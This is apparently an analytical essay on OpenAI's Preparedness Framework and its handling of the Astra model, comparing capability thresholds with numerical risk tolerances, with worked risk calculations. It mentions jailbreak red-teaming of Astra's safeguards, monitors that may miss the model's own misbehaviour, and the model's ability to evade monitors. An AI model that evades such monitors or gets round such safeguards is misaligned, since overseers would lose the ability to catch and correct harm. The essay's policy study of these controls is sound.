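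The halt can also end before protections are in place, because a company can write a standard much faster than it can meet one. It could decide that Critical models need encrypted storage and constant monitoring, then resume training the same day without either. METR lists halting conditions among the common elements of AI companies' safety policies, and describes them as commitments to stop if dangerous capabilities emerge before the right protections "can be put in place". Requiring protections to be in place is stricter than requiring them to be specified, although they can still fail.

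Other parts of Version 2 require more than the halt rule does. OpenAI requires additional safeguards both for models that have reached Critical and for models that it forecasts will. It also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk throughout the development of a Critical model, so a written specification wouldn't satisfy the framework as a whole. But the procedure for judging whether safeguards are sufficient is designed for proposed deployments. OpenAI describes no equivalent procedure for deciding that a training run may resume, and SaferAI's criticism is strongest on this point.

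### What OpenAI does before a model crosses a level

OpenAI's defenders can reply that High is the early trigger, and that the safeguards it requires are already running by the time a Critical model arrives. The amount of warning depends on how fast models improve. According to OpenAI, it deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. By 7 August, about six months later, it could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

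In biology, the warning period between High and Critical has been longer. OpenAI was preparing for its models to reach High in June 2025, and in September 2026 Astra still fell short of the pass marks for Critical. Astra got the highest scores yet on virology troubleshooting in tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. But it did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens, and worse on another of SecureBio's tests.

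Six months is enough only if a company can build the next set of safeguards within that time. If Critical safeguards took nine months, a company that began work when it reached High would be three months short and would have to halt or accept the extra risk.

Consecutive models can also differ greatly. OpenAI tested whether its models could break through software similar to the outer layer of its own defences. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, succeeded against one of 22 targets, and the next model, Astra, succeeded against ten. OpenAI has further layers of protection behind such software, but anyone who had judged the outer layer by Sol's results would have greatly overestimated how well it would hold against Astra.

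OpenAI tries to gain time by starting work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a level, before any formal decision. It is already doing this for Critical capability in biology, where it is developing four scenarios to study in depth. It also held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists, which helped it decide which abilities to test for and expanded its list of possible safeguards.

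This approach depends on forecasts, and OpenAI has misjudged a model before. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted one unreleased model had gone unmonitored because OpenAI underestimated it.

OpenAI also guards against acting late by treating a model as having reached a level when it can't rule this out, as it did with Astra in biology. Uncertainty then leads to more safeguards, but the practice only corrects for doubt about whether a model has reached the level. If the level itself is too close to catastrophe, a company that applies it cautiously may still act too late.

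Acting much earlier would hinder defenders, who use proof-of-concept exploits to check whether a flaw is serious. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed only 2.4% of requests for such exploits, compared with 92% under the looser settings that OpenAI offers to vetted defenders. Similar restrictions on a much weaker model would obstruct the same work while preventing few attacks, because the model could give attackers little help.

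### What happened with Astra

Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so it tests both the critics' complaint and OpenAI's replies. OpenAI reached its initial conclusion on the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of promising test results and expert assessments, and announced it the next day. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this may have been the first time a leading AI company publicly slowed a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

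After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI had already paused some frontier training for two weeks, so the threshold doesn't account for the whole slowdown. The table shows what happened from 7 August.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's public position on Astra | Work on hold | Work that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical | Internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements | Work that met them, under monitoring |
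| 18 August | May be Critical | The largest planned training run and many other workloads | Smaller-scale training and tests |
| 28 August | No new announcement | Some small experimental runs | The large training run, which OpenAI restarted under new requirements |
| 1 September | Critical | Some small experimental runs | Preparations for release |
| 3 September | Critical | No new pause announced | Public release |

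OpenAI reported that these restrictions caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The threshold therefore led OpenAI to hold back work that it wanted to do.

OpenAI also classified Astra cautiously. The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's experts had seen Astra defeat only two. To avoid the label, a company could have argued that two systems are not many.

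### Whether OpenAI followed the halt rule

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. But for a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified those safeguards, and OpenAI never announced a halt to all development of Astra.

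OpenAI could say that the rule didn't yet apply, because on 7 August it had concluded only that Astra might be Critical. But then its precautionary practice would be weaker than it sounds, because a model that might be Critical would get some of the required treatment but not the halt.

Alternatively, OpenAI could say that it had already specified the stricter controls, so any work that met them could continue. This fits its announcement better, but it also illustrates SaferAI's complaint, because a company that can specify a standard by the day it announces the problem may not have to halt at all.

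It is also unclear whether the controls met a Critical standard. Version 2 lists security practices and example safeguards for High models, but has no equivalent list for Critical ones. On 7 August, OpenAI was still putting its stricter controls in place, including isolated test environments and better protection for the model's weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy the model. By 18 August, OpenAI had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements for its research.

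On 1 September, OpenAI said the safeguards for a model like Astra had to prevent attackers from using it against hardened systems, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. These requirements are close to a Critical standard, but they don't specify how often the safeguards must succeed or how quickly they must work.

OpenAI tested the safeguards before the release. Four private organisations tried to find jailbreaks, and were told which layer of protection had blocked their attempts, but found none serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. It also required new versions of Astra to pass alignment tests before its staff could use them.

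The evidence was weaker for harm that the model might cause on its own initiative, where OpenAI relied mainly on having trained the model well. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors might miss misbehaviour or respond only after the damage was done, and that for some requests from outside developers the monitors could raise an alert but not pause the model automatically. Six days after the release, it added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

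OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Astra came out 27 days after the first announcement about Critical capability and two days after OpenAI confirmed the rating. The safeguards already built for High models may have left little work to do, as the framework intends, or OpenAI may have accepted whatever protections it could finish in time. Outsiders could have compared the safeguards with a Critical standard if OpenAI had published one before Astra existed.

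OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not publish a new version before releasing Astra. It promised a revision on 18 August. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said work on a framework for its new training practices was still under way. OpenAI does not appear to have published a finished replacement for Version 2 by early December.

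### What a stated tolerance would have changed

A stated tolerance would have given OpenAI a basis for deciding where to set the High and Critical thresholds. In the earlier invented example, a High biology model without safeguards carries a 4% yearly chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people. A model just below High might carry a 3% chance, and the framework would require no safeguards for it. OpenAI's ordinary safety measures would probably reduce that risk, but the framework doesn't specify by how much.

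A company that accepted at most a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would have to require safeguards for much weaker models, while one that accepted 5% could wait until models reached High. Critics can show that few steps separate a level from disaster, but they need a standard for acceptable risk to show that the level is too close. The objection to where the levels sit therefore depends partly on the objection that OpenAI states no risk tolerance.

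A tolerance could also have determined how much work to pause on 7 August. Suppose OpenAI's limit for models in development had been a 0.1% chance of severe harm per year. Staff might have put the chance that Astra was Critical at 50%, and estimated that a Critical model under the existing controls had a 1% yearly chance of causing severe harm. If the risk was negligible when Astra was not Critical, the overall estimate would have been 0.5% per year, five times the limit. OpenAI would have had to pause the work until new controls removed at least 80% of the risk. With a limit of 1%, it could have continued as before.

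OpenAI's actual response fell between these two. It may have been the right amount of caution, but OpenAI published no estimate or limit that would let anyone check.

The limit would have needed careful wording. At a risk of 0.5% per year, four weeks of work carries a risk of about 0.04%, so a manager who wanted to keep training could have argued that a month without the new controls would use less than half of the yearly allowance. OpenAI could rule out this argument by limiting the rate of risk at any given time, so that even a short period of dangerous work would break the limit.

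A risk tolerance wouldn't have settled whether Astra was Critical, and it might not have delayed the release. If OpenAI had estimated that the safeguards reduced the yearly risk to 0.05%, it could have released the model on the same day under a 0.1% limit. But it would have had to explain how the estimate accounted for Astra's ability to evade monitors, and outside experts could have challenged the figure.

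On 29 September, after Astra's release, OpenAI added information to the system card about dots, a set of always-on agents powered by Astra. Dots didn't change the model's capability level, but agents that run all the time give a model more opportunities to cause harm. The framework requires a new assessment if a significant change in deployment means the old reports no longer reasonably apply, which is a matter of judgment. A yearly limit on Astra's total risk would have required OpenAI to add the risk from dots to the risk it had already accepted.

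## Numerical limits proposed instead

A yearly limit on an AI model's total risk would be new for OpenAI, but regulators of aircraft, reactors and dangerous cargo have used similar limits for decades. Critics of OpenAI's wording want a comparable limit for AI, and they have described what it should contain and built models for testing a release against it.

### Limits in other industries

Koessler and colleagues collected most of the limits in the table. The American reactor limit comes from SaferAI's *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an introduction to its methods.

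| Industry | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| American aviation | A failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| American nuclear power | Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| British nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
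| British transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year, acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Swiss tunnels and fixed installations | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion per year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

These limits are hard to compare because they use different units. If airlines together fly 10 million hours a year and just meet the aviation limit, there is about a 1% chance per year of such a failure. A country with 100 reactors that just meet the American limit also has about a 1% chance per year of core damage, though core damage may harm nobody outside the plant.

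A limit for AI would need to specify what it applies to, too, and the choice would change how strict it is. With a limit for each model, the total risk could grow with every release. A limit for each company would prevent OpenAI from splitting its risk among several models, but the total would still grow with the number of companies.

Limits on the risk to an individual don't transfer well to AI. Many regulators accept a 1 in a million chance per year that an activity kills a given person, which is strict for the few thousand people who live near a chemical plant. Applied to eight billion people, the same limit would permit an average of 8,000 deaths a year. The hypothetical biology model from earlier sections, with a 4% yearly chance of killing 5,000 people, would cause an average of 200 deaths a year, so it could go on sale under this limit without any safeguards.

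Regulators often set a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once, and this kind of limit suits AI better. Koessler and her co-authors cite a survey that found the acceptable level for an accident that kills 1,000 people varied from 1 in a million per year to 1 in 100 billion. Governments can therefore choose a number, but these precedents don't establish which one is right for AI.

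Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Some looked at the risks people already accept, such as driving. Few compared costs and benefits systematically. Maritime regulators did so by working out how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks and applying the same ratio to shipping. They measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect advances in basic science.

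SaferAI draws its main lesson from the history of nuclear power. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic attempt to calculate the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked the estimates, and the commission partly rejected them in 1979. But the study had also found that much of the danger came from seemingly minor faults, and the Three Mile Island accident began with such faults that same year. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* concludes that even poor estimates can be useful because they expose assumptions that others can correct. The example is a good reason to publish risk estimates, but a weaker reason to approve a reactor or an AI model based on the first ones.

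### What a risk threshold would contain

Koessler and colleagues offer a template for AI in which the chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. They suggest a period of 12 months, which fits the way companies plan, but point out that a biological weapon can take several years to develop. A company that counted only attacks in the first year after a release could miss most of the danger. The limit probably has to cover harm worldwide, because AI companies have customers everywhere. It could count only direct harms that would not have happened without the model, such as an attack by someone who used it, and exclude indirect ones, such as the effects of job losses.

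To set the limit, a company or regulator has to weigh the possible harm against the benefits and decide how much the cost of safeguards should matter. Because the estimates will be uncertain, it also has to decide whether approving a dangerous model would be worse than delaying a safe one. If so, it should choose a lower limit.

The company can then use the limit to help set its capability thresholds. It looks for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit without safeguards, using near misses, smaller incidents and trends in test results as evidence.

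A stated limit could raise or lower OpenAI's thresholds. Koessler and her co-authors write that AI companies tend to ask whether a capability could cause a catastrophe, but not how likely it is to. They warn that this can make thresholds too strict, for instance if people who want to cause harm can't access the model, or if society has improved its defences. Critics who think High and Critical are too close to catastrophe expect a stated limit to lower them, but a company that did the calculation honestly might find that one of them should be higher.

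A common limit would also let people compare risks across areas. OpenAI uses "High" for both biology and cybersecurity, but its framework doesn't show that the two levels involve similar risks. If High meant a 4% yearly chance of 1,000 deaths in one area and a 0.1% chance in the other, OpenAI could save more lives by moving some of its safety staff to the first.

Even so, Koessler and colleagues want capability thresholds to drive most decisions, with estimated risk as one consideration among several. If a company's risk estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to run further tests or notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the release.

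This advice leaves companies a lot of freedom. A company could find that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk and keep the threshold anyway, because the capability is very beneficial or because the company has good reason to distrust the risk estimate. OpenAI could follow the advice and still release a model whose estimated risk was above its limit. If it published both the estimate and the limit, though, it would have to explain why.

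Koessler and her co-authors also suggest a way to make it harder for a company to produce a conveniently low estimate. The company could ask different experts about each stage of a biological attack, such as acquiring the pathogen, growing it and releasing it, instead of asking every expert for the total risk. No single expert would then control the total, although whoever designed the stages would still influence it.

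### What the Berkeley and xAI thresholds leave out

Two other proposals come closer to naming outcomes that nobody should accept. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, covers eight areas of risk: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human oversight, manipulation, deception, toxic content, discrimination and economic disruption. The team worries that companies concentrate on single catastrophes and neglect damage that builds up gradually.

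The Berkeley team wants developers to compare a model with a suitable baseline and decide whether the model causes a "minimal" or "substantial" increase in risk. Developers should estimate both the likelihood and the severity of harm, leave a safety margin for errors, and consult outsiders about what is intolerable. The team prefers "good, not perfect" thresholds to waiting for better data.

But Raman and colleagues say they "do not explicitly draw red lines", and they don't recommend definitive probabilities. They explain that estimates for rare catastrophes may vary widely and give no clear line. Their report lists things for OpenAI to consider when it sets a limit, and it covers harms that the Preparedness Framework excludes. However, two companies could follow all of it and accept very different risks.

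xAI went further in one respect with its figures of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) applies to requests that pose a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of greater harm than that. But xAI gave no maximum probability and no period of time, and "non-trivial" could mean 1% or 0.001%. It also used the figures to describe which requests deserve special attention, and not as a condition for releasing a model. In the terms used earlier, they are a severity definition.

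xAI published a numerical condition for release to address misalignment. A model had to be dishonest in less than half of its answers on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Anyone could check whether a model had passed, but AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that the test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A company could meet this condition without knowing anything about how likely a disaster is.

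xAI has revised its policy since then. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 31 December, adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk as part of its scope and mentions quantitative thresholds that the company "may utilize". A further version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), followed in June.

### How SaferAI turns test scores into risk estimates

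SaferAI has tried to supply the missing probabilities, starting with cyberattacks. The nine models by Murray and colleagues cover attacks ranging from fraudulent invoices sent by amateurs to the theft of secrets by government hackers, and include ransomware attacks on small businesses.

The team first considers attackers who get no useful help from AI. It breaks the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. The attackers have to get into the network, gain greater privileges, spread to other machines, copy the data and encrypt it. If any essential step fails, the attack fails, so the team multiplies the probabilities that each step succeeds. Each probability assumes that the attackers have completed the previous step.

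Attackers can try more than one method for some steps. If two independent methods have a 50% and a 40% chance of success, both fail 30% of the time (50% × 60%), so attackers who try both complete the step 70% of the time.

For ransomware, the team estimated that each attempt has a 6.4% chance of success. It assumed 10 criminal groups, each making 200 attempts a year, and about $0.8 million in damage from each successful attack:

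10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

Even this starting point required guesswork. Two sources suggested that about 30% of victims pay the ransom, while a large survey put the figure above 56%. The team chose 30%, partly because the survey may have covered only each company's worst attack.

The team used two sets of test tasks to estimate the effect of AI: Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The team asked experts how likely the attackers would be to complete a step if they had a model that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. It asked similar questions about the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage.

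This method is called expert elicitation. SaferAI's earlier *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that nuclear regulators use it when there have been too few accidents to estimate the risk by counting them. SaferAI approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, the nine gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop led by forecasters with strong track records, and answered again.

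The model had ten uncertain inputs and five levels of task difficulty, so each expert made 50 estimates per round. The process took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for one type of attack. For the other eight types, SaferAI had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds.

A computer then combined the answers by picking one expert at random, drawing a value for each input from that expert's plausible range, and multiplying the values to estimate yearly damage. The team repeated this 100,000 times. The results show how often the damage would exceed any given amount, so a company can compare them with a limit stated as a probability.

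A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* asked whether experts would do better if SaferAI described the AI model and asked them to estimate the total damage directly. Multiplying narrow estimates can miss important effects. For example, if attacks become very profitable, more criminals will join in and companies will spend more on defence. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that separate answers show where the risk comes from and where people disagree. But it acknowledged that it hadn't tested which approach is more accurate, and said it would like to use direct estimates to check the detailed ones.

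### How wide the estimates are

The table shows the simulated experts' results for ransomware attacks on small businesses. According to the model, the true value has a 5% chance of being below the low figure and a 5% chance of being above the high one.

| Estimate | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups, with the AI of late 2025 | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Attempts per group per year, with the AI of late 2025 | 71 | 215 | 588 |
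| Yearly damage, with the AI of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Yearly damage, with AI that can solve every test task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

With the AI of late 2025, the high estimate of the damage is about 200 times the low one. If a regulator limited the damage from this kind of attack to $500 million a year, the true figure could, by these estimates, be anywhere from one fifty-seventh of the limit to three and a half times the limit.

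The most likely figure is almost the same as the $102 million estimated without AI, although SaferAI calculated the two differently. A company looking only at the most likely outcome might conclude that AI had added nothing. The case for caution depends on the high estimates, so a limit needs to specify how sure the company must be that it has stayed below that limit.

The human experts gave similar probabilities to the simulated ones for individual steps, but much higher figures for the number of attackers and the damage. Their estimates of AI's effect on total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high. SaferAI's results for the other eight kinds of attack may therefore be too low.

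Oddly, the simulated experts' estimates made AI appear to reduce the risk in two of the nine models, those for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that unreliable AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, which is plausible. But they also gave narrower ranges than those in the no-AI estimate, and cutting off the highest values lowers the average even if nothing else changes. At least part of the apparent benefit therefore came from the method. Human experts made mistakes too. One estimated that, on one input, attackers with AI would do only a third as well as attackers without it.

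The risk models omit safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can use all of an AI model's abilities, because determined users can still get around most protections. To include safeguards, they suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. OpenAI would have to supply that probability for its own models, and its Safeguards Reports would be a natural place for it.

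SaferAI is now applying the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it is taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control over AI. So although it asks OpenAI for a numerical tolerance, it doesn't expect to estimate every risk in the same way.

### Working back from a limit in 2026

SaferAI's models start with an AI system's abilities and end with an estimate of damage. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, work in the opposite direction, from a limit on damage to the access a company can allow. They wanted a minimum standard for all the leading companies.

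One proposal sets a limit of $1 billion a year on the extra damage from cyberattacks. It starts from an estimate by researchers at the policy centre GovAI that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI. It then estimates how many more attacks would happen, and how many more would succeed, if anyone could pay to use a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview from April 2026. The extra damage comes to about $68 billion a year.

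To keep the damage below $1 billion, the company would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have through an ordinary public service. It could use identity checks, monitoring, stronger refusals or a short list of approved users. Anterola and colleagues don't claim that any existing programme achieves this.

Their figure for cybercrime without AI could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and their results are proportional to it. The first and last rows of the table apply that scaling.

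| Yearly cybercrime damage without AI | Extra damage with public access | Access allowed under a $1 billion limit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $14 billion | 7.4% |
| $500 billion | $68 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | $136 billion | 0.7% |

Unrestricted public access exceeds the limit in every row, so that conclusion holds even if this input is wrong by a factor of ten. But whether a particular set of safeguards is good enough does depend on the input. A company that cut access to 3% would meet the limit in the first row and exceed it in the other two.

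The other inputs are weaker, since the team chose most of them for illustration. Nearly three quarters of the extra damage comes from common crimes such as phishing, though about $18 billion remains without them. The calculation also leaves out any help that AI gives defenders. Unlike the California law that inspired the limit, it adds up a year of mostly small crimes, so it measures something quite different from the catastrophes in OpenAI's framework.

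Anterola and colleagues still base their proposed trigger for safeguards on capabilities. A company would have to act once its model completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget. No model had done this before 2026. In ten attempts each, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded twice and Mythos Preview six times. They stress that the trigger does not depend on their damage estimates being correct.

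The proposal requires the lower end of a statistical confidence range to be above zero, which is meant to avoid relying on one lucky result. But with the chosen method, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds at least once, so a single success would still be enough.

The team didn't produce a number for biology. It divided an attack into six stages, from choosing a pathogen to evading detection, but found that most existing tests cover planning and laboratory knowledge. There are no generally accepted tests of how much AI helps someone prepare a pathogen for release or spread it. The team gave no figures for attempts or deaths.

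Others have begun with narrower questions. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* collection includes 2026 reports on self-spreading malware and attacks on the American power grid. According to the grid report, a catastrophic attack would have to cut off power to around 100 million people for about a week, making it roughly 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a power grid. Studying a single route to disaster can't give OpenAI a total, but it can help establish what an attacker would have to achieve.

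### A worked example for biology

No published risk model covers every step from a limit on mass deaths to a safeguard target, so every number in this example is invented. A company decides that its AI model may add at most a 0.1% chance per year of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people.

Without the model, 20 groups around the world attempt such an attack each year. Full access to the model improves each group's chance of success at two of the five steps.

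| Step | Chance of success without the model | Chance of success with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Make a workable plan | 20% | 50% |
| Obtain the pathogen | 10% | 10% |
| Grow enough of it | 5% | 20% |
| Prepare it for release | 50% | 50% |
| Release it before anyone intervenes | 20% | 20% |
| All five steps | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The model makes each group ten times as likely to succeed. It also encourages another 20 groups to try, but only if they can get its help. The expected number of successful attacks per year is:

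- without the model: 20 groups × 0.01% = 0.002
- with the model and no safeguards: 40 groups × 0.1% = 0.04
- added by the model: 0.04 − 0.002 = 0.038

For such small numbers, the expected number of attacks almost equals the probability of at least one attack. A release without safeguards would therefore add a risk of about 3.8% per year, 38 times the limit.

Safeguards reduce this in proportion to the share of groups they stop. If they failed for half of the groups, the model would add 1.9%. To find the highest acceptable failure rate, the company divides its limit by the risk without safeguards:

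0.1% ÷ 3.8% = about 2.6%

The safeguards have to stop at least 97.4% of groups, so they can fail for at most about 1 group in 38. Under the stricter of the two British limits for transporting dangerous substances, 1 in a million per year, they could fail for only about 1 in 38,000. The choice of limit affects how reliable the safeguards must be as much as anything in the risk model does.

A failure here means that a group eventually gets the help it wants, even if the model refuses many of its requests first. Suppose each group can try 50 jailbreaks, each with the same independent chance of working. To keep the overall failure rate at 2.6%, each jailbreak can have only about a 1 in 1,900 chance of working. In practice, the attempts wouldn't be independent, and the company might ban a group before its 50th. But a per-request refusal rate, like the 91.5% that OpenAI published for Astra, can't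 show whether a company has met such a target without a figure for how many times people can try.

The company can also use the calculation to set a capability threshold. If its best safeguards fail for 10% of groups, a model that still attracts 20 extra groups can raise each group's chance of success from 0.01% to at most 0.03%. The added risk is then 10% × (40 × 0.03% − 20 × 0.01%), or 0.1%. The company should therefore set its threshold where a model triples a group's chance of success. OpenAI's threshold for High, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, could mean either a doubling or a tenfold increase.

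The number of groups is probably the hardest input to estimate, because people who plan such attacks try to avoid detection. The next table shows the results of changing this number by a factor of ten in each direction while keeping everything else the same.

| Groups without the model | Groups with the model | Attacks added per year without safeguards | Highest acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
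| 2 | 4 | 0.0038 | 26% |
| 20 | 40 | 0.038 | 2.6% |
| 200 | 400 | 0.38 | 0.26% |

In the first row, the company could release the model with safeguards that stop three groups in four. In the last row, it would have to stop all but about 1 in 380, which might mean offering the model only to approved laboratories. A tenfold error is realistic. In SaferAI's risk model, the high estimate for the number of ransomware groups was about 16 times the low one, and police know far more about ransomware groups than about these groups.

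Other inputs matter less. If the groups' chance of success without the model were ten times lower, at 0.001%, the acceptable failure rate would fall only from 2.6% to 2.5%, because nearly all of the risk comes from groups that use the model. The company would learn more by asking intelligence agencies how many groups exist than by refining its estimate of what they can do alone. If it can't narrow the range, it can plan for the worst row and aim for a failure rate of 0.26%, but it would then turn away many legitimate users to guard against attackers who may not exist.

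## The case for acting on capabilities

In the worked example for biology, the safeguards the company needed depended on how many groups might attempt an attack, which it couldn't know within a factor of ten. But it could have tested whether its model helps a novice grow a pathogen. Defenders of capability thresholds want to base decisions on the measurable part of the risk.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have responded directly to SaferAI's scores or to its request for a stated risk tolerance. The Preparedness Framework and later posts, which OpenAI wrote for other purposes, explain why it uses capability thresholds.

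### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI tracks a dangerous capability only if it can test for abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". In Version 2, it moved nuclear weapons from the areas it tracks to those it only researches, partly because nobody can fully study their development without classified information. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. The rule keeps the thresholds testable, but it can leave even a likely harm without a threshold because that harm is hard to test for.

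Measuring a model's capabilities is most useful when it shows that the model lacks a dangerous one. If an AI model gives attackers no help at all, it adds no risk of misuse, however many attackers there are. OpenAI relied on this reasoning until 2025, when it wrote that its models' "own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to deploy. Once a model does help, the number of attackers and the damage they could do matter again. A capability threshold therefore works well for deciding whether a model needs safeguards, but poorly for deciding whether it has enough.

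OpenAI also points out that a new kind of risk may need strong safeguards before the harm has ever happened. Simple statistics support this. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year, and there has been none for *n* years. The highest yearly chance *p* that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the solution to:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After three years without a catastrophe, the annual probability of one could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. A company would need about 3,000 such years to show from experience alone that the probability was below 0.1%. A capability test, by contrast, produces a result before the model is released.

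OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* puts more weight on experience. It describes safety as a science that the company learns from theory and from releasing models in stages and watching what happens. This approach works for problems that start small, such as a new jailbreak, but less well for the harms in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI tracks because they would be immediate or irreversible.

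OpenAI also reasons that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". A company can keep a model's skill at biology and make misuse harder by checking who its users are. OpenAI therefore judges capability separately from safeguards. This has an advantage that OpenAI doesn't state. If a company reviewed a model only when the estimated risk with safeguards was too high, it might never review a dangerous model with excellent filters, and it would be unprepared if someone got past them. Under OpenAI's rule, that model counts as High whether or not the filters work.

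But if safeguards can change the risk while the capability stays the same, the capability level can't show when the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's reasoning on this point matches SaferAI's.

OpenAI's last reason is that evidence needs "holistic judgment", for example about how robust a test's method is. Astra's perfect score on a set of known browser flaws shows why, since the model may have memorised some of them. Under a fixed rule, the score would have counted in full. But a company can use judgment to interpret evidence and still apply a fixed limit. A panel could debate whether the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.05% or 0.5%, then compare its answer with a 0.1% limit that it could not change.

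### Safety cases and a shared limit

In September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documents before any developer continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and warned that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

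A safety case still depends on what counts as safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that the system doesn't pose unacceptable risk. If OpenAI claimed that a training run had less than a 0.1% chance of causing severe harm, a reviewer would know what the evidence had to show, but if it claimed only that the run was acceptably safe, the reviewer would first have to guess how much risk OpenAI accepts. Better safety cases would make a missing tolerance more obvious.

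Two months later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November, proposed a different kind of limit. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that they want AI companies to share these limits and to loosen them as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each capability threshold, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

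As a yardstick for progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures a model's skill at predicting text. The company considers this the "closest approximation of model IQ" that it has. The score depends on the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If a model gave the three words of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity would be 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on intelligence would be a minimum perplexity.

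Altman and Brockman say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They don't say where to set it, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary that borrows the post's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

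Downes is right that the proposal doesn't yet rule out any model. But it does clarify OpenAI's position. The company evidently doesn't object to numerical limits as such, since it is willing to consider one on a general measure of ability, which is a weaker indicator of danger than a test of hacking or biology. Its reservations must be about putting numbers on the probability of harm.

### Competitors and fixed commitments

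The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, has defended capability thresholds more explicitly than OpenAI has. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares several kinds of threshold, including these:

| Kind of threshold | What triggers action | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | The computing power used to train a model | Simple to measure | Can miss small dangerous models and catch large harmless ones |
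| Capability | What a model can do | Easier to measure than risk, and closer to harm than computing power | Can miss how people will use the model after its release |
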